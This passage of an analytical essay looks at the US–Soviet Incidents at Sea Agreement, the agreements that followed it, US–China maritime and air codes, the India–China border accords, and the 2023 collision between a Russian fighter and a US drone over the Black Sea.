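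Redden and Saunders offer another explanation, which is compatible with the agreement having worked. By 1970 the Soviets had their own intelligence ships and long-range aircraft operating off the American coasts, and these were as easy to harass as the American ones. Their growing merchant fleet was also vulnerable, because the Soviet Navy could not protect it everywhere. Each side therefore had something to lose if the other stopped observing the rules. The written agreement still mattered, because it set out for captains which acts their governments had given up and gave the navies a channel for complaints.

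### The annual review at work

Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in May 1973, told his delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. Above all he wanted them to be honest. When the Soviets' luggage missed its connection in New York and his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely answered that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. When Weinel landed in Moscow a year later, his luggage arrived in a little over four minutes, as he remembered it, while the reception committee checked their watches.

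The 1980 review took place in much worse circumstances. After the six alleged violations around the USS Harlan County, there were two more incidents on 20 and 26 April. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review, which was due to start in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought about delaying it or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. On 29 April, Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended approving a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

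M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against cancelling the review, because the Soviets might claim that the Americans had broken the agreement by not attending and that it would have to be renegotiated. Cifrino also pointed out that navies used the review to seek redress for violations, so violations were a poor reason to cancel it. The Pentagon agreed, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned.

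Winkler does not report what the Soviets answered, so the episode is not good evidence that the review changed anyone's conduct on that occasion, though it is good evidence that the review could survive a crisis. The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who repeatedly said that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

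The meetings stayed austere under Reagan. Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York and Newport, but the 1981 delegation saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. In 1982 the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, forbade the American delegation to stay overnight anywhere outside Moscow. Winkler nevertheless describes the talks from 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

At a news conference three weeks after the 1983 meeting, Lehman gave the clearest account of what the reviews had achieved. When some type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about how American aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers flying out towards American exercises. The US Navy discussed these complaints with them and changed its procedures.

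Lehman's account is more persuasive than the annual figures because he belonged to an administration that rarely praised Soviet conduct, and he volunteered that his own navy had changed its behaviour after a Soviet complaint. However, he gave no figures, and he had a reason to speak well of the agreement because he was responsible for the American side of it.

### Two failures in the 1980s

On 1 September 1983 the Soviets shot down a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island. American and Japanese ships searched for the wreck, and the Soviet Navy tried to interfere. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the channel INCSEA provides. Foley, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and that the Soviets stopped.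 At the 1984 review Kurth found the Soviets conciliatory and open about what their ships had done.

INCSEA gave the Americans a way to get the harassment stopped, although it did not prevent it. This is the best single piece of evidence for the complaints procedure, but it depends on the memories of American admirals. A Soviet account might give other reasons for backing off, such as the ships having finished what they were trying to do there.

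The collisions of February 1988 had a different cause. Since 1979 the United States had run a programme of sending warships into waters where it thought coastal states claimed too much control. Under this programme, the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron entered waters just off Crimea to exercise innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a state's territorial sea if it does nothing threatening. Two Soviet warships deliberately rammed them.

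The Soviet captains knew where the American ships were and hit them on purpose, because the two governments disagreed about whether the ships had a right to be there. Better seamanship would not have prevented the collision. Pedrozo lists it among the problems with INCSEA, which both sides generally followed, but the agreement does not apply in territorial waters and could not have settled that dispute.

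The review still helped, because it let a naval officer listen to the other side and then tell his own that it was partly to blame. According to McKinney, a Soviet admiral complained at that summer's meeting that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed and later recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States implicitly accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right provocatively. That bargain required governments, and they took a year and a half to reach it.

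### Since 2014

The meetings became almost a formality after the Cold War. After 34 years of meetings, an American officer used the occasion to discuss including the Russians in joint maritime work around the world, according to Stars and Stripes' *U.S. invites Russian navy to participate in global missions*. At the fortieth anniversary in 2012, the delegations drank vodka together in Washington. Pedrozo wrote that year that INCSEA had "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling between the two sides.

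In April 2014, a month after Russia annexed Crimea, a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook. *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) recounts two explanations later given on Russian state television. Alexander Vitko, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet at the time, said the flight was meant to show a resolve to use force. President Putin said he had neither made the decision nor been told about it, and called it "hooliganism" by the commanders. The flight was therefore probably a deliberate threat rather than pilot error, whether a commander acted without asking Putin, as Putin's account implies, or was carrying out government policy.

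The European Leadership Network, a think tank, counted almost 40 potentially dangerous incidents between Russian and Western forces by November 2014, according to The Moscow Times (2015). Many of these probably involved countries other than the United States, so the total is weak evidence about INCSEA. But the American and Russian navies did not meet to discuss avoiding clashes between the start of the Ukraine crisis and June 2015, when they met in Naples. They had apparently missed a review in 2014, when the incidents made one especially important.

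In April 2016 Russian aircraft flew at the Donald Cook again, over two days in the Baltic. They came within an estimated thirty feet at one point and left wakes in the water around the ship, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). According to a headline from TASS, the Russian state news agency, the destroyer was about 70 kilometres from a Russian naval base. That is close enough to explain Russian interest but well outside the 12-mile territorial sea, so INCSEA applied. A pass at thirty feet is hard to reconcile with a pilot's duty of "greatest caution and prudence". A few days later a Russian fighter rolled over an American reconnaissance aircraft.

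The following years make Winkler's spring 2016 description of the two events, as "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record, look too generous. Both navies agreed to uphold the agreement at a review in Moscow that June, and they met again in each of the next three years. But Russian intercepts of American aircraft were still on the agenda in 2017, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and again in 2018 and 2019. Lehman had described practices that stopped once the Americans complained about them at a review, but the intercepts continued.

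The two sides also sometimes disagreed about who was at fault, as they had in 1967, before the agreement. In June 2019 the American cruiser USS Chancellorsville and the Russian destroyer Admiral Vinogradov came within about 50 metres of each other in the Philippine Sea while the cruiser was recovering a helicopter. The US Navy said that the Russian ship had accelerated and closed from behind. The Russian Navy said that the cruiser had abruptly changed direction and cut across the destroyer's path.

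The navies skipped their annual meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). The month before, Admiral Michael Gilday, the head of the US Navy, had said he was open to updating the agreement (Kirsanov, *The US Navy is ready to discuss updating the agreement*, 2021). Russia invaded Ukraine nine months after the meeting.

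There appears to be no public record of a review since then. Neither government seems to have announced an end to the meetings, and the navies could have met privately, but they had publicised every review since 2015. The agreement remains in force. *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Карташов, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia's embassy in Copenhagen still called such agreements with NATO countries an important way to build military trust, and complained that Denmark would not discuss one.

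Complaints of the sort that an admiral would once have raised in person have become public threats. In June 2024 Russia's Defence Ministry said that an increase in American drone flights over the Black Sea was making incidents in the air more likely, and it promised a response, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says U.S. Drones Over Black Sea Risk Direct Clash With NATO* (2024). A Russian fighter and an American drone had collided there the year before.

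### Why it held for so long

The usual explanation starts with shared danger. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the most important reason for signing, though they admit the evidence does not let them weigh the reasons precisely. The air clashes of the 1950s had been easier to contain because ground controllers directed the pilots throughout. By 1970 large fleets were meeting all over the world, and a collision could draw in nearby ships before either government understood what was happening.

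This is a convincing reason to have an agreement but a less convincing reason to keep to it, because danger can also be useful. Two navies that both fear a war can still disagree about which of them should back off first, and one may raise the risk of an accident to make the other leave. Redden and Saunders describe China's harassment of American surveillance ships this way, using the strategist Thomas Schelling's phrase, a "threat that leaves something to chance". Vitko's account of the 2014 flight also fits that description well, as does the ramming off Crimea.

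Violations are also easy to notice. A destroyer's crew can see and photograph a bomber flying over its deck without help from satellites or inspectors, which is an advantage over arms control agreements that limit what a country may keep in its factories or silos. This let American officials take the Harlan County complaints to the Soviet attaché quickly and with dates. But in the Chancellorsville case, both crews saw the near-collision from 50 metres away, and their navies still blamed each other. Violations are easiest to establish when they involve something INCSEA bans outright, such as aiming a gun, and hardest when they depend on who should have turned.

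Low publicity probably helped, though the evidence is thin. Mustin could hardly have agreed with a Soviet admiral in front of television cameras that an American operation was provocative. The navies have continued to limit publicity. After the 2021 meeting, the US Navy disclosed little beyond the date and general topics (Mccurdy, 2021, *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*). But Lehman praised the reviews at a news conference without harming them, and the navies met as planned two months after photographs of the 2016 passes appeared around the world. Discretion seems to make concessions easier, but the agreement could work without it.

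The evidence is strongest for the professional channel between the navies. McKinney reports that Winkler considers the attaché link and the annual review essential to the agreement's durability, and Winkler found in his dissertation that they changed the two navies' behaviour more successfully than ordinary diplomacy did. The cases support this finding. The Soviet Navy stopped interfering with the search for KAL 007 after an American protest, the US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers, and Mustin carried a Soviet complaint back to Washington.

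The Soviet Navy also had its own reasons to protect the channel and keep its captains from wrecking the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation for years, thought the Americans saw INCSEA as a technical agreement, while Soviet naval officers valued it because it set them apart from the rest of their armed forces. No other Soviet service dealt directly with an American counterpart. This contact brought the navy prestige, and perhaps a larger share of the budget, in a country that had always thought of itself as a land power.

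That incentive worked only as long as the admirals controlled what their ships and aircraft did. It could not help much in 1988, when the dispute was about territory, or after 2014, when Russian commanders used close passes to send a political message. The passes continued even though the navies kept meeting through most of those later years. A channel like this can correct conduct only if neither government has chosen it.

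## How have later agreements and codes fared?

Other governments thought INCSEA was worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that made incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow. Britain signed in 1986, more than fifteen years after the Ark Royal collision, and West Germany in 1988. France, Italy and Norway followed in 1989, Spain and the Netherlands in 1990, and Canada in 1991. Greece and Portugal also signed with the Soviet Union. Turkey signed with Russia in 2004, and their agreement took effect in 2008.

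These agreements largely repeat INCSEA's rules, though the later ones add a clause on lasers. Most date from the last years of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev was improving relations with the West and naval encounters were probably becoming calmer anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the agreements made much difference. The list also omits Denmark, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, even though Russian and Western forces often meet in the Baltic.

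China has accepted several texts that borrow from INCSEA, but its ships and aircraft have continued to make dangerous approaches to American ones.

### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In Moscow on 12 June 1989, the heads of the two superpowers' armed forces, Mikhail Moiseev and William Crowe, signed a second US–Soviet agreement, which the United Nations published as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990). It took effect on 1 January 1990 and covers soldiers and vehicles on land as well as ships and aircraft. It expressly covers the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops.

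The two governments promised to take measures against four activities when their forces were close to each other in peacetime: straying across the other side's border, using a laser in a way that could cause injury or damage, hampering the other side's forces in an agreed "special caution area", and jamming the signals that control those forces when this could cause harm.

The border rules are the most detailed. If an American military aircraft loses an engine and drifts towards Soviet territory, its crew must keep trying to contact the Soviet forces, who must reply with instructions and whatever help they can give. The aircraft then either leaves or lands where the Soviets direct it. If it lands, the Soviets must look after the crew, let them speak to an American attaché or consul as soon as possible, protect the aircraft, help to repair it and help it leave at the earliest opportunity.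 If the crew has lost its way and the Soviets notice first, they must try to warn it. These rules came six years after the Soviets shot down KAL 007, but they would not have protected that flight because they cover only military aircraft.

The rules on lasers and jamming depend on complaints. Troops who intend to use a potentially harmful laser near the other side must try to give notice. If the other side thinks it is already the target of one, it radios a complaint, and the troops who receive it must investigate and switch the laser off if it could do harm. A unit that detects jamming may also tell the other side, which must act quickly to end the interference if it finds its own forces responsible. This procedure suits accidental jamming better than deliberate jamming. The source of a radio signal is harder to prove than the aim of a gun, which a sailor can photograph, and the agreement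 leaves the accused side to decide whether it is to blame.

A special caution area is a region where both sides have forces and agree to take extra care. Either government may propose one, the other may refuse, and either may end the arrangement later. The agreement requires the commanders there to stay in contact on radio frequencies listed in an annex, but it does not keep anyone out of the area.

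Much of the rest of the agreement comes from INCSEA. Ships use the special signals the two navies had already developed, complaints go through the defence attachés, and a joint military commission meets at least once a year. Either side can leave on six months' notice.

The agreement also shows that two governments can write rules while they disagree about the law. In June 1989 they had not settled their dispute over innocent passage, which had led to the ramming off Crimea sixteen months earlier. They attached a statement that the new agreement did not affect rights of navigation, including the right of warships to innocent passage. This let them sign then and settle the dispute in September.

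The Soviet Union broke up less than two years after the agreement took effect, so the forces it was written for had little time to test it.

### What China and the Pacific navies have agreed

The first US–China text, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, dates from 19 January 1998. In it, the two defence ministries agreed to set up a "consultation mechanism to strengthen military maritime safety". According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the American delegation kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because its Cold War associations did not suit the relationship Washington wanted with Beijing.

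The 1998 agreement provides for meetings but contains no rules for captains or pilots. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* repeats a description of it as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". That description is harsh, because much of INCSEA's value came from its annual review. But American and Soviet officers had a written record of each side's promises to use at their reviews, and the Americans and Chinese had no equivalent for sixteen years.

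The navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regional forum that includes the American and Chinese navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in Qingdao in April 2014. It sets out how commanders should communicate when they meet unexpectedly and lists acts that a prudent commander should avoid. The list resembles INCSEA's bans on mock attacks and bright lights, but adds fire-control radars and harmful lasers. A fire-control radar measures a target's position precisely enough to aim a weapon at it, so switching one on can look like the start of an attack. CUES is not binding, however, and uses "should" where INCSEA uses "shall".

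Later in 2014 the United States and China agreed two memoranda, which War on the Rocks describes as non-binding. In one, each side agrees to notify the other of major military activities. The other sets out rules of behaviour for encounters and refers to CUES for guidance. In September 2015, during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two sides added an annex on encounters between military aircraft.

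Under the 2015 annex, the parties should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (The Diplomat, 2015). INCSEA has escape clauses too, such as the one on navigation lights, but this qualification is much more damaging because it applies to the rules in general. A pilot sent to drive away a reconnaissance aircraft could say that flying close to it was a mission requirement.

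| Text | Parties | Legal force | Main content | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements on the INCSEA model, 1986–2004 | Moscow and eleven other NATO members, one by one | Binding | INCSEA's rules, with lasers added from 1989 | Consultations between the two sides |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | United States and Soviet Union | Binding | Accidental border crossings, lasers, jamming, special caution areas | Attachés and a yearly joint commission |
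| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Commits them to consult | Meetings, with no rules for encounters | Yearly meeting and working groups |
| CUES, 2014 | Navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium | Non-binding | Signals, safe distances, acts to avoid | Discussion in the Symposium |
| Rules of behaviour, 2014, with air annex, 2015 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Non-binding | Encounters between ships and between aircraft | Review at the meetings under the 1998 agreement |

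### Collisions and close passes

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft. According to Kraska and Pedrozo's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016), the American aircraft was more than 75 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China held the crew of 24 for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

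The consultation agreement was three years old by then and did not help much. The South China Morning Post says the crisis showed its limits, and Eurasia Review criticises it for neither preventing the collision nor resolving what followed. Rules like those of 1989 would have closely fitted the second part of the crisis, because they cover a damaged military aircraft that has to land in the other country. They would have required China to let the crew contact American officials as soon as possible and to help the aircraft leave. The damaged EP-3 was still in Hainan eleven weeks after the collision, when a South China Morning Post photograph from 18 June shows it on its way to a work area at an airfield. It is far from certain that Beijing would have honoured such rules after losing a pilot, but the Americans would have had a specific promise to cite.

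The Chinese fighter had flown near the EP-3 on purpose but presumably had not meant to hit it, so the case resembles that of the Soviet bomber that crashed beside the carrier Essex, where harassment ended in an accident. An encounter between the American destroyer USS Decatur and a Chinese destroyer on 30 September 2018 is closer to the deliberate collisions off Crimea. The Decatur was contesting China's claims near a reef that China occupies in the South China Sea. The Chinese ship came within 45 yards of the Decatur's bow, according to the US Navy, and the Decatur turned to avoid a collision. China's defence ministry replied that American warships were threatening Chinese sovereignty.

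By 2018 the United States and China had CUES and both memoranda. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the Decatur encounter and another close approach, in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023, as breaches of the rules of the road that the US–China maritime memorandum should also have ruled out. A few days before the Taiwan Strait incident, the US military accused a Chinese fighter pilot of an unnecessarily aggressive manoeuvre near one of its reconnaissance aircraft.

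The problem in the air seems to have become much worse. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over about two years, more than in the whole of the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. Like the American figures from the Cold War, these come from one side and do not include the number of safe encounters. Calling an intercept "coercive" also involves a judgement about the pilot's purpose. But the increase is so large that a change in reporting is unlikely to explain all of it.

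Those two years began in autumn 2021, and China did not suspend the maritime safety talks until August 2022, so the lack of meetings cannot explain the whole increase. CUES and the air annex applied throughout but did not prevent the increase.

### How China explains the danger

China blames the United States for these incidents. After the close approach in the Taiwan Strait in 2023, it accused Washington of deliberately "provoking risk" by sending vessels near China's shores, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). On this view, an encounter becomes dangerous when an American ship or aircraft comes to spy on China or defy its claims.

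The argument has some force. Almost all of these encounters happen near China rather than the United States, and the Americans could end most of them by staying away. A Soviet admiral made a similar complaint after the collisions off Crimea, and his American counterpart, Henry Mustin, partly agreed. But an American ship can be in the Taiwan Strait without coming within 150 yards of a Chinese one. A Chinese captain who closes to that distance creates a danger of collision, whether or not the American ship has a legal right to be there.

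The disagreement also affects what each side wants from talks. China-US Focus explains that the United States gives priority to crisis management and China to crisis prevention. The Americans want to know how pilots should behave and whom to call if there is a collision. The Chinese want to prevent crises by dealing with the cause, which they take to be the American operations. Beijing could even see a better telephone line as against its interests, because it would make those operations safer for the United States to continue.

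### Talks that stop and start

China has repeatedly cut off military contacts when relations worsen. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists suspensions during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and after the EP-3 collision. China suspended the meetings under the 1998 agreement again after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The CNAS study suggests that China regards these contacts as a reward for American behaviour it considers less hostile. If so, the contacts are likely to be suspended when they would be most useful.

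Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume high-level military communication. On 21 December the two countries' most senior officers held a video conference, and a Chinese delegation met American officials at the Pentagon in early January, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

The next interruption was narrower. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, which *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) calls the first breakdown in a year. The Vietnamese research site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông attributes the refusal to American arms sales to Taiwan, but notes that the maritime safety meeting under the 1998 agreement went ahead as planned. At that meeting, in Qingdao, China, the two militaries discussed how to operate safely in the air and at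 sea and how to avoid "unintended escalation" (Sim, *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*).

China had thus cancelled a political meeting but kept a working one, much as the Pentagon kept the INCSEA review in 1980 but declined the entertainment. One case does not show that China has given up its habit of stopping talks. The habit is not only Chinese, since American officials considered postponing the 1980 review, and the one due in 2014 apparently did not take place. But INCSEA's reviews survived most crises, while China has stopped its talks with the United States several times.

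Contacts increased again after a slow start to President Trump's second term. In early November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced that he and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to The Watch. Robson (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". Robson also reports that the Chinese ambassador welcomed the improvement but listed four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge, starting with Taiwan.

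According to a release published after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the American and Chinese militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Their working group on the subject met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, in Washington. Cynthia Carras, who is responsible for China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese.

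The two governments described the meeting differently, though neither announced a signing. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions practical measures, additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, quoted by Global Times (2026), spoke first of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, and asked the United States to "properly manage differences".

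Neither government appears to have announced a signed memorandum since. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations, so the delay this time seems to have come at least partly from Washington. The two sides were trying to reach agreement before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the day after that meeting, does not mention a signed memorandum. It reports that the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship and that Xi, at a separate summit with Trump and Russia's president, called for setting up crisis communication mechanisms.

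The older channel, under the 1998 agreement, was more active. The two militaries held a working group in Hawaii in May and their annual meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. At both they reviewed how each side had followed the rules of behaviour for encounters, and in Shanghai they chose topics for 2027. These meetings resemble the INCSEA review. Public accounts do not identify the incidents the officers discussed or show whether anyone changed a procedure afterwards, so there is no public evidence yet to compare with John Lehman's claim that Soviet practices stopped after American complaints.

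The Russian agency Sputnik, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Hegseth and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, might soon visit China. A visit would be another sign of progress. No one in Paparo's post has been there since 2015.

### Why the rules fit this relationship less well

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their navies to be free to sail the oceans, so INCSEA could start from the freedom of the high seas and go on to how ships should behave there. The United States and China do not agree on that starting point, because China claims control over military activity in waters that the United States regards as open to everyone. According to the CNAS study, the Chinese would believe that an incident took place in their own sea or airspace, such as inside the line they draw around most of the South China Sea, while the Americans would see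 the same incident as a challenge to freedom of navigation that they could not ignore.

Bowers explains that a state with a disputed claim at sea has to keep sending ships to assert it, because it cannot occupy open water the way it can station troops along a land border. In the data he uses, disputed boundaries account for over 40 per cent of the disputes between states at sea. When an American patrol contests a Chinese claim and a Chinese ship tries to drive it off, both are doing what their governments sent them to do. Rules for avoiding accidents can make such encounters a little safer, but they cannot settle the dispute that causes them.

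China may also gain from appearing dangerous, if fear of a collision persuades Washington to send fewer patrols. The Soviet Navy could use the same tactic, but Soviet ships abroad could be harassed in return. China is less exposed. According to The Diplomat, the two countries' surveillance efforts clash above, on and under China's near seas, so American crews depend on Chinese restraint much more often than the other way round. This may change if Chinese warships and spy ships operate more often near Hawaii or Alaska, where they would benefit from American restraint.

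It is difficult to prove that a Chinese pilot is carrying out such a policy. He may be showing off, or he may have misjudged the distance. But if more than 180 intercepts in two years were mostly the work of reckless individuals, Chinese commanders had plenty of time to stop them. The commanders seem more likely to have tolerated the intercepts, and in at least some cases to have encouraged them.

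The last difficulty is that many of China's ships at sea do not belong to its navy. Its coast guard patrols disputed waters, and so does a maritime militia of fishing boats whose crews take orders from the state. INCSEA and CUES are codes for navies, so China can use a fishing boat to obstruct an American ship without breaking either one. An agreement can cover other forces, as the 1989 agreement did by including the US Coast Guard and Soviet border troops in its definition of armed forces. Extending that definition to fishing boats would be much harder, since China would first have to admit that it directs them.

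### Should the two countries have an INCSEA of their own?

Proposals for a US-Chinese incidents-at-sea agreement usually follow an incident. The blog post *Incidents at Sea* argued for one after Chinese vessels confronted an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. It quoted Hans Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, who said an agreement to regulate the two countries' military operations was long overdue. The blogger thought the 1998 consultation agreement had clearly not been enough.

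Pedrozo thinks well of INCSEA but opposes a similar agreement with China. UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea* summarises his objections. He argues that the Soviet Navy had global reach and the Chinese navy did not, so an agreement would give China a status it had not earned, and that American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea are "diametrically opposed and cannot be reconciled". INCSEA is also an agreement between navies, which limits its use with a country that relies heavily on non-naval vessels.

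The objection about status was doubtful in 2012 and is weaker now that China's navy operates far from home. It also assumes that an agreement is a reward for the other side, and American officials criticise China for treating military talks as a reward.

The legal objection is more serious. INCSEA permits surveillance from a safe distance. China would weaken its own claim if it signed such a rule for waters where it says foreign surveillance is unlawful, but exempting those waters would exclude the places where most of the incidents happen. The new rules could copy the 1989 agreement and state that they leave each side's view of the law untouched. That would protect both legal positions on paper, but it would not change any orders Chinese captains have to drive the Americans away.

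Kraska and Pedrozo go further in their joint article, written after the two countries had agreed the air annex, and call the annex worse than superfluous. They argue that international law already had rules for aircraft, and that a vague new text adds ambiguity while the two governments still lack a real shared understanding. They also think that a deal between only two countries helps China's claims. They criticise a belief, which they attribute to many American lawyers and officials, that more agreements make the world safer even when nobody complies with them.

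The record supports part of this criticism. The annex did not prevent the surge in intercepts after 2021, and its wording gives pilots an easy excuse. But Kraska and Pedrozo do not show that the annex caused the surge or weakened American complaints. The annex gives the Americans a Chinese commitment to cite at the yearly meetings, although its qualifications make that commitment easy to dispute.

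The article for the U.S. Naval Institute opposes a new agreement on more optimistic grounds, arguing that the mechanisms behind INCSEA's success already exist in the understandings between Washington and Beijing. On paper this is largely true. The two countries have rules about aiming weapons, agreed signals, yearly meetings and, since 2008, a telephone link between their defence ministries. A new title would add little to these. But the US–China texts lack INCSEA's binding commitments, and the meetings have lacked the continuity of INCSEA's.

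According to the CNAS study, confidence-building measures are likely to work best when they build on existing texts and concern behaviour the other side can check. The study recommends amending the US–China rules to cover uncrewed craft. It argues that China has its own reasons to cooperate, including a military doctrine that stresses keeping control during a crisis. But it also warns that negotiating an agreement can use up trust, and that in a crisis one side may treat a violation as a reason to escalate.

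There is some evidence that bad relations do not rule out progress. According to War on the Rocks, the agreement on the telephone link came after a year in which China had tested an anti-satellite weapon and refused American warships shelter in Hong Kong from a storm. The two memoranda of 2014 followed a dispute over American charges against Chinese military hackers. China has sometimes signed agreements when relations were bad, though it has also cut off talks at such times. Its record of using the agreements during a crisis is much poorer.

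### Could an incident start a war anyway?

How much these failures matter depends on whether a collision is likely to escalate. Bowers is fairly reassuring. He counts 422 acts between American and Soviet vessels and aircraft from 1950 to 1984 that at least one side said went beyond peaceful operations, and no war followed. Ships can separate quickly without giving up territory, other forces usually take time to arrive, and investigations give governments a reason to wait. When a torpedo sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010 and killed 46 sailors, an international team took almost two months to officially blame North Korea. By then the pressure for immediate retaliation had eased.

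The CNAS study agrees that few major wars have begun by accident but argues that the risk between the United States and China is higher. In a battle with modern missiles, the side that lands the first effective attack has a large advantage. A commander who believes an attack has begun or is about to begin therefore has a strong reason not to wait for an investigation. The Chinese military plans to strike suddenly in a major war, and its missiles would be most effective against ships in port and aircraft on the ground.

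Bowers's best examples of recent naval combat are three gun battles between North and South Korea, which lasted between eight and about thirty minutes and did not spread. He notes that they did not involve missiles. His evidence is therefore good for collisions and small clashes, which make up nearly all of the record, but much thinner for the case that worries CNAS. An ordinary collision between an American and a Chinese ship would probably end in angry statements. A collision would be more dangerous if both sides were already preparing for war over Taiwan, and CNAS expects that one or both might set confidence-building measures aside in such a crisis.

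### India and China

China's border with India provides a test on land. The two countries never agreed on where the border runs, but from the 1990s they signed several agreements on how their troops should behave near it, including limits on military build-ups. A 1996 agreement forbade either side from opening fire within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces.

On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with fists and clubs in the Galwan Valley, in the Himalayas. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. The CNAS study concludes that the agreements had led the troops to fight without firearms, and so may have prevented more deaths, though they did not prevent these.

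India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, gave a more precise explanation three days after the fight. He said the Indian soldiers were carrying guns but, by long-standing practice under the agreements of 1996 and 2005, did not use them in face-offs. If he was right, soldiers obeyed a ban on firing while men around them were being beaten to death. The agreements were not the only reason for this restraint, since a gun battle between two nuclear powers could have spread along the border. But a ban on firing is easier to follow than a general duty of restraint, because every soldier on both sides knows at once when somebody has broken it.

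The ban was broken in September 2020, when each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first shots on that border in 45 years. According to CNAS, some Indians now regard the agreements as nearly meaningless because both countries regularly violate them.

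## Do encounter rules work for ships and aircraft without crews?

On 14 March 2023 a Russian Su-27 fighter intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, over the Black Sea. The fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of the drone and hit its propeller. According to the Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, quoted in C4ISRNET's *Downing of MQ-9 Reaper is latest US drone lost in contested zone* (2023), the damage left the drone "unflyable, uncontrollable", so the Americans brought it down.

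Russia denied that its fighter had touched the drone. It said the drone manoeuvred abruptly and fell into the sea after entering a zone that Russia had declared for its war in Ukraine, according to JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023). The denial is hard to believe, because the drone filmed the encounter. Stills in RNZ's *The Black Sea drone incident highlights the loose rules* (2023) show the fighter releasing fuel as it approaches, and the drone's damaged propeller afterwards. The zone is also a weak defence, because the collision happened over international waters and foreign drones could still lawfully fly over parts of the Black Sea, as Euronews' *A reckless and unprofessional act* (2023) explains.

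### Why INCSEA did not protect the drone

*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) says the Russian pilot's conduct would have violated INCSEA if the MQ-9 had carried a crew. Thomas Shugart is a retired American submarine officer who also wrote the CNAS study of US–China rules. The treaty's text supports his reading, because its definition of aircraft covers only manned ones. INCSEA therefore bound the pilot but gave him no duty toward the drone.

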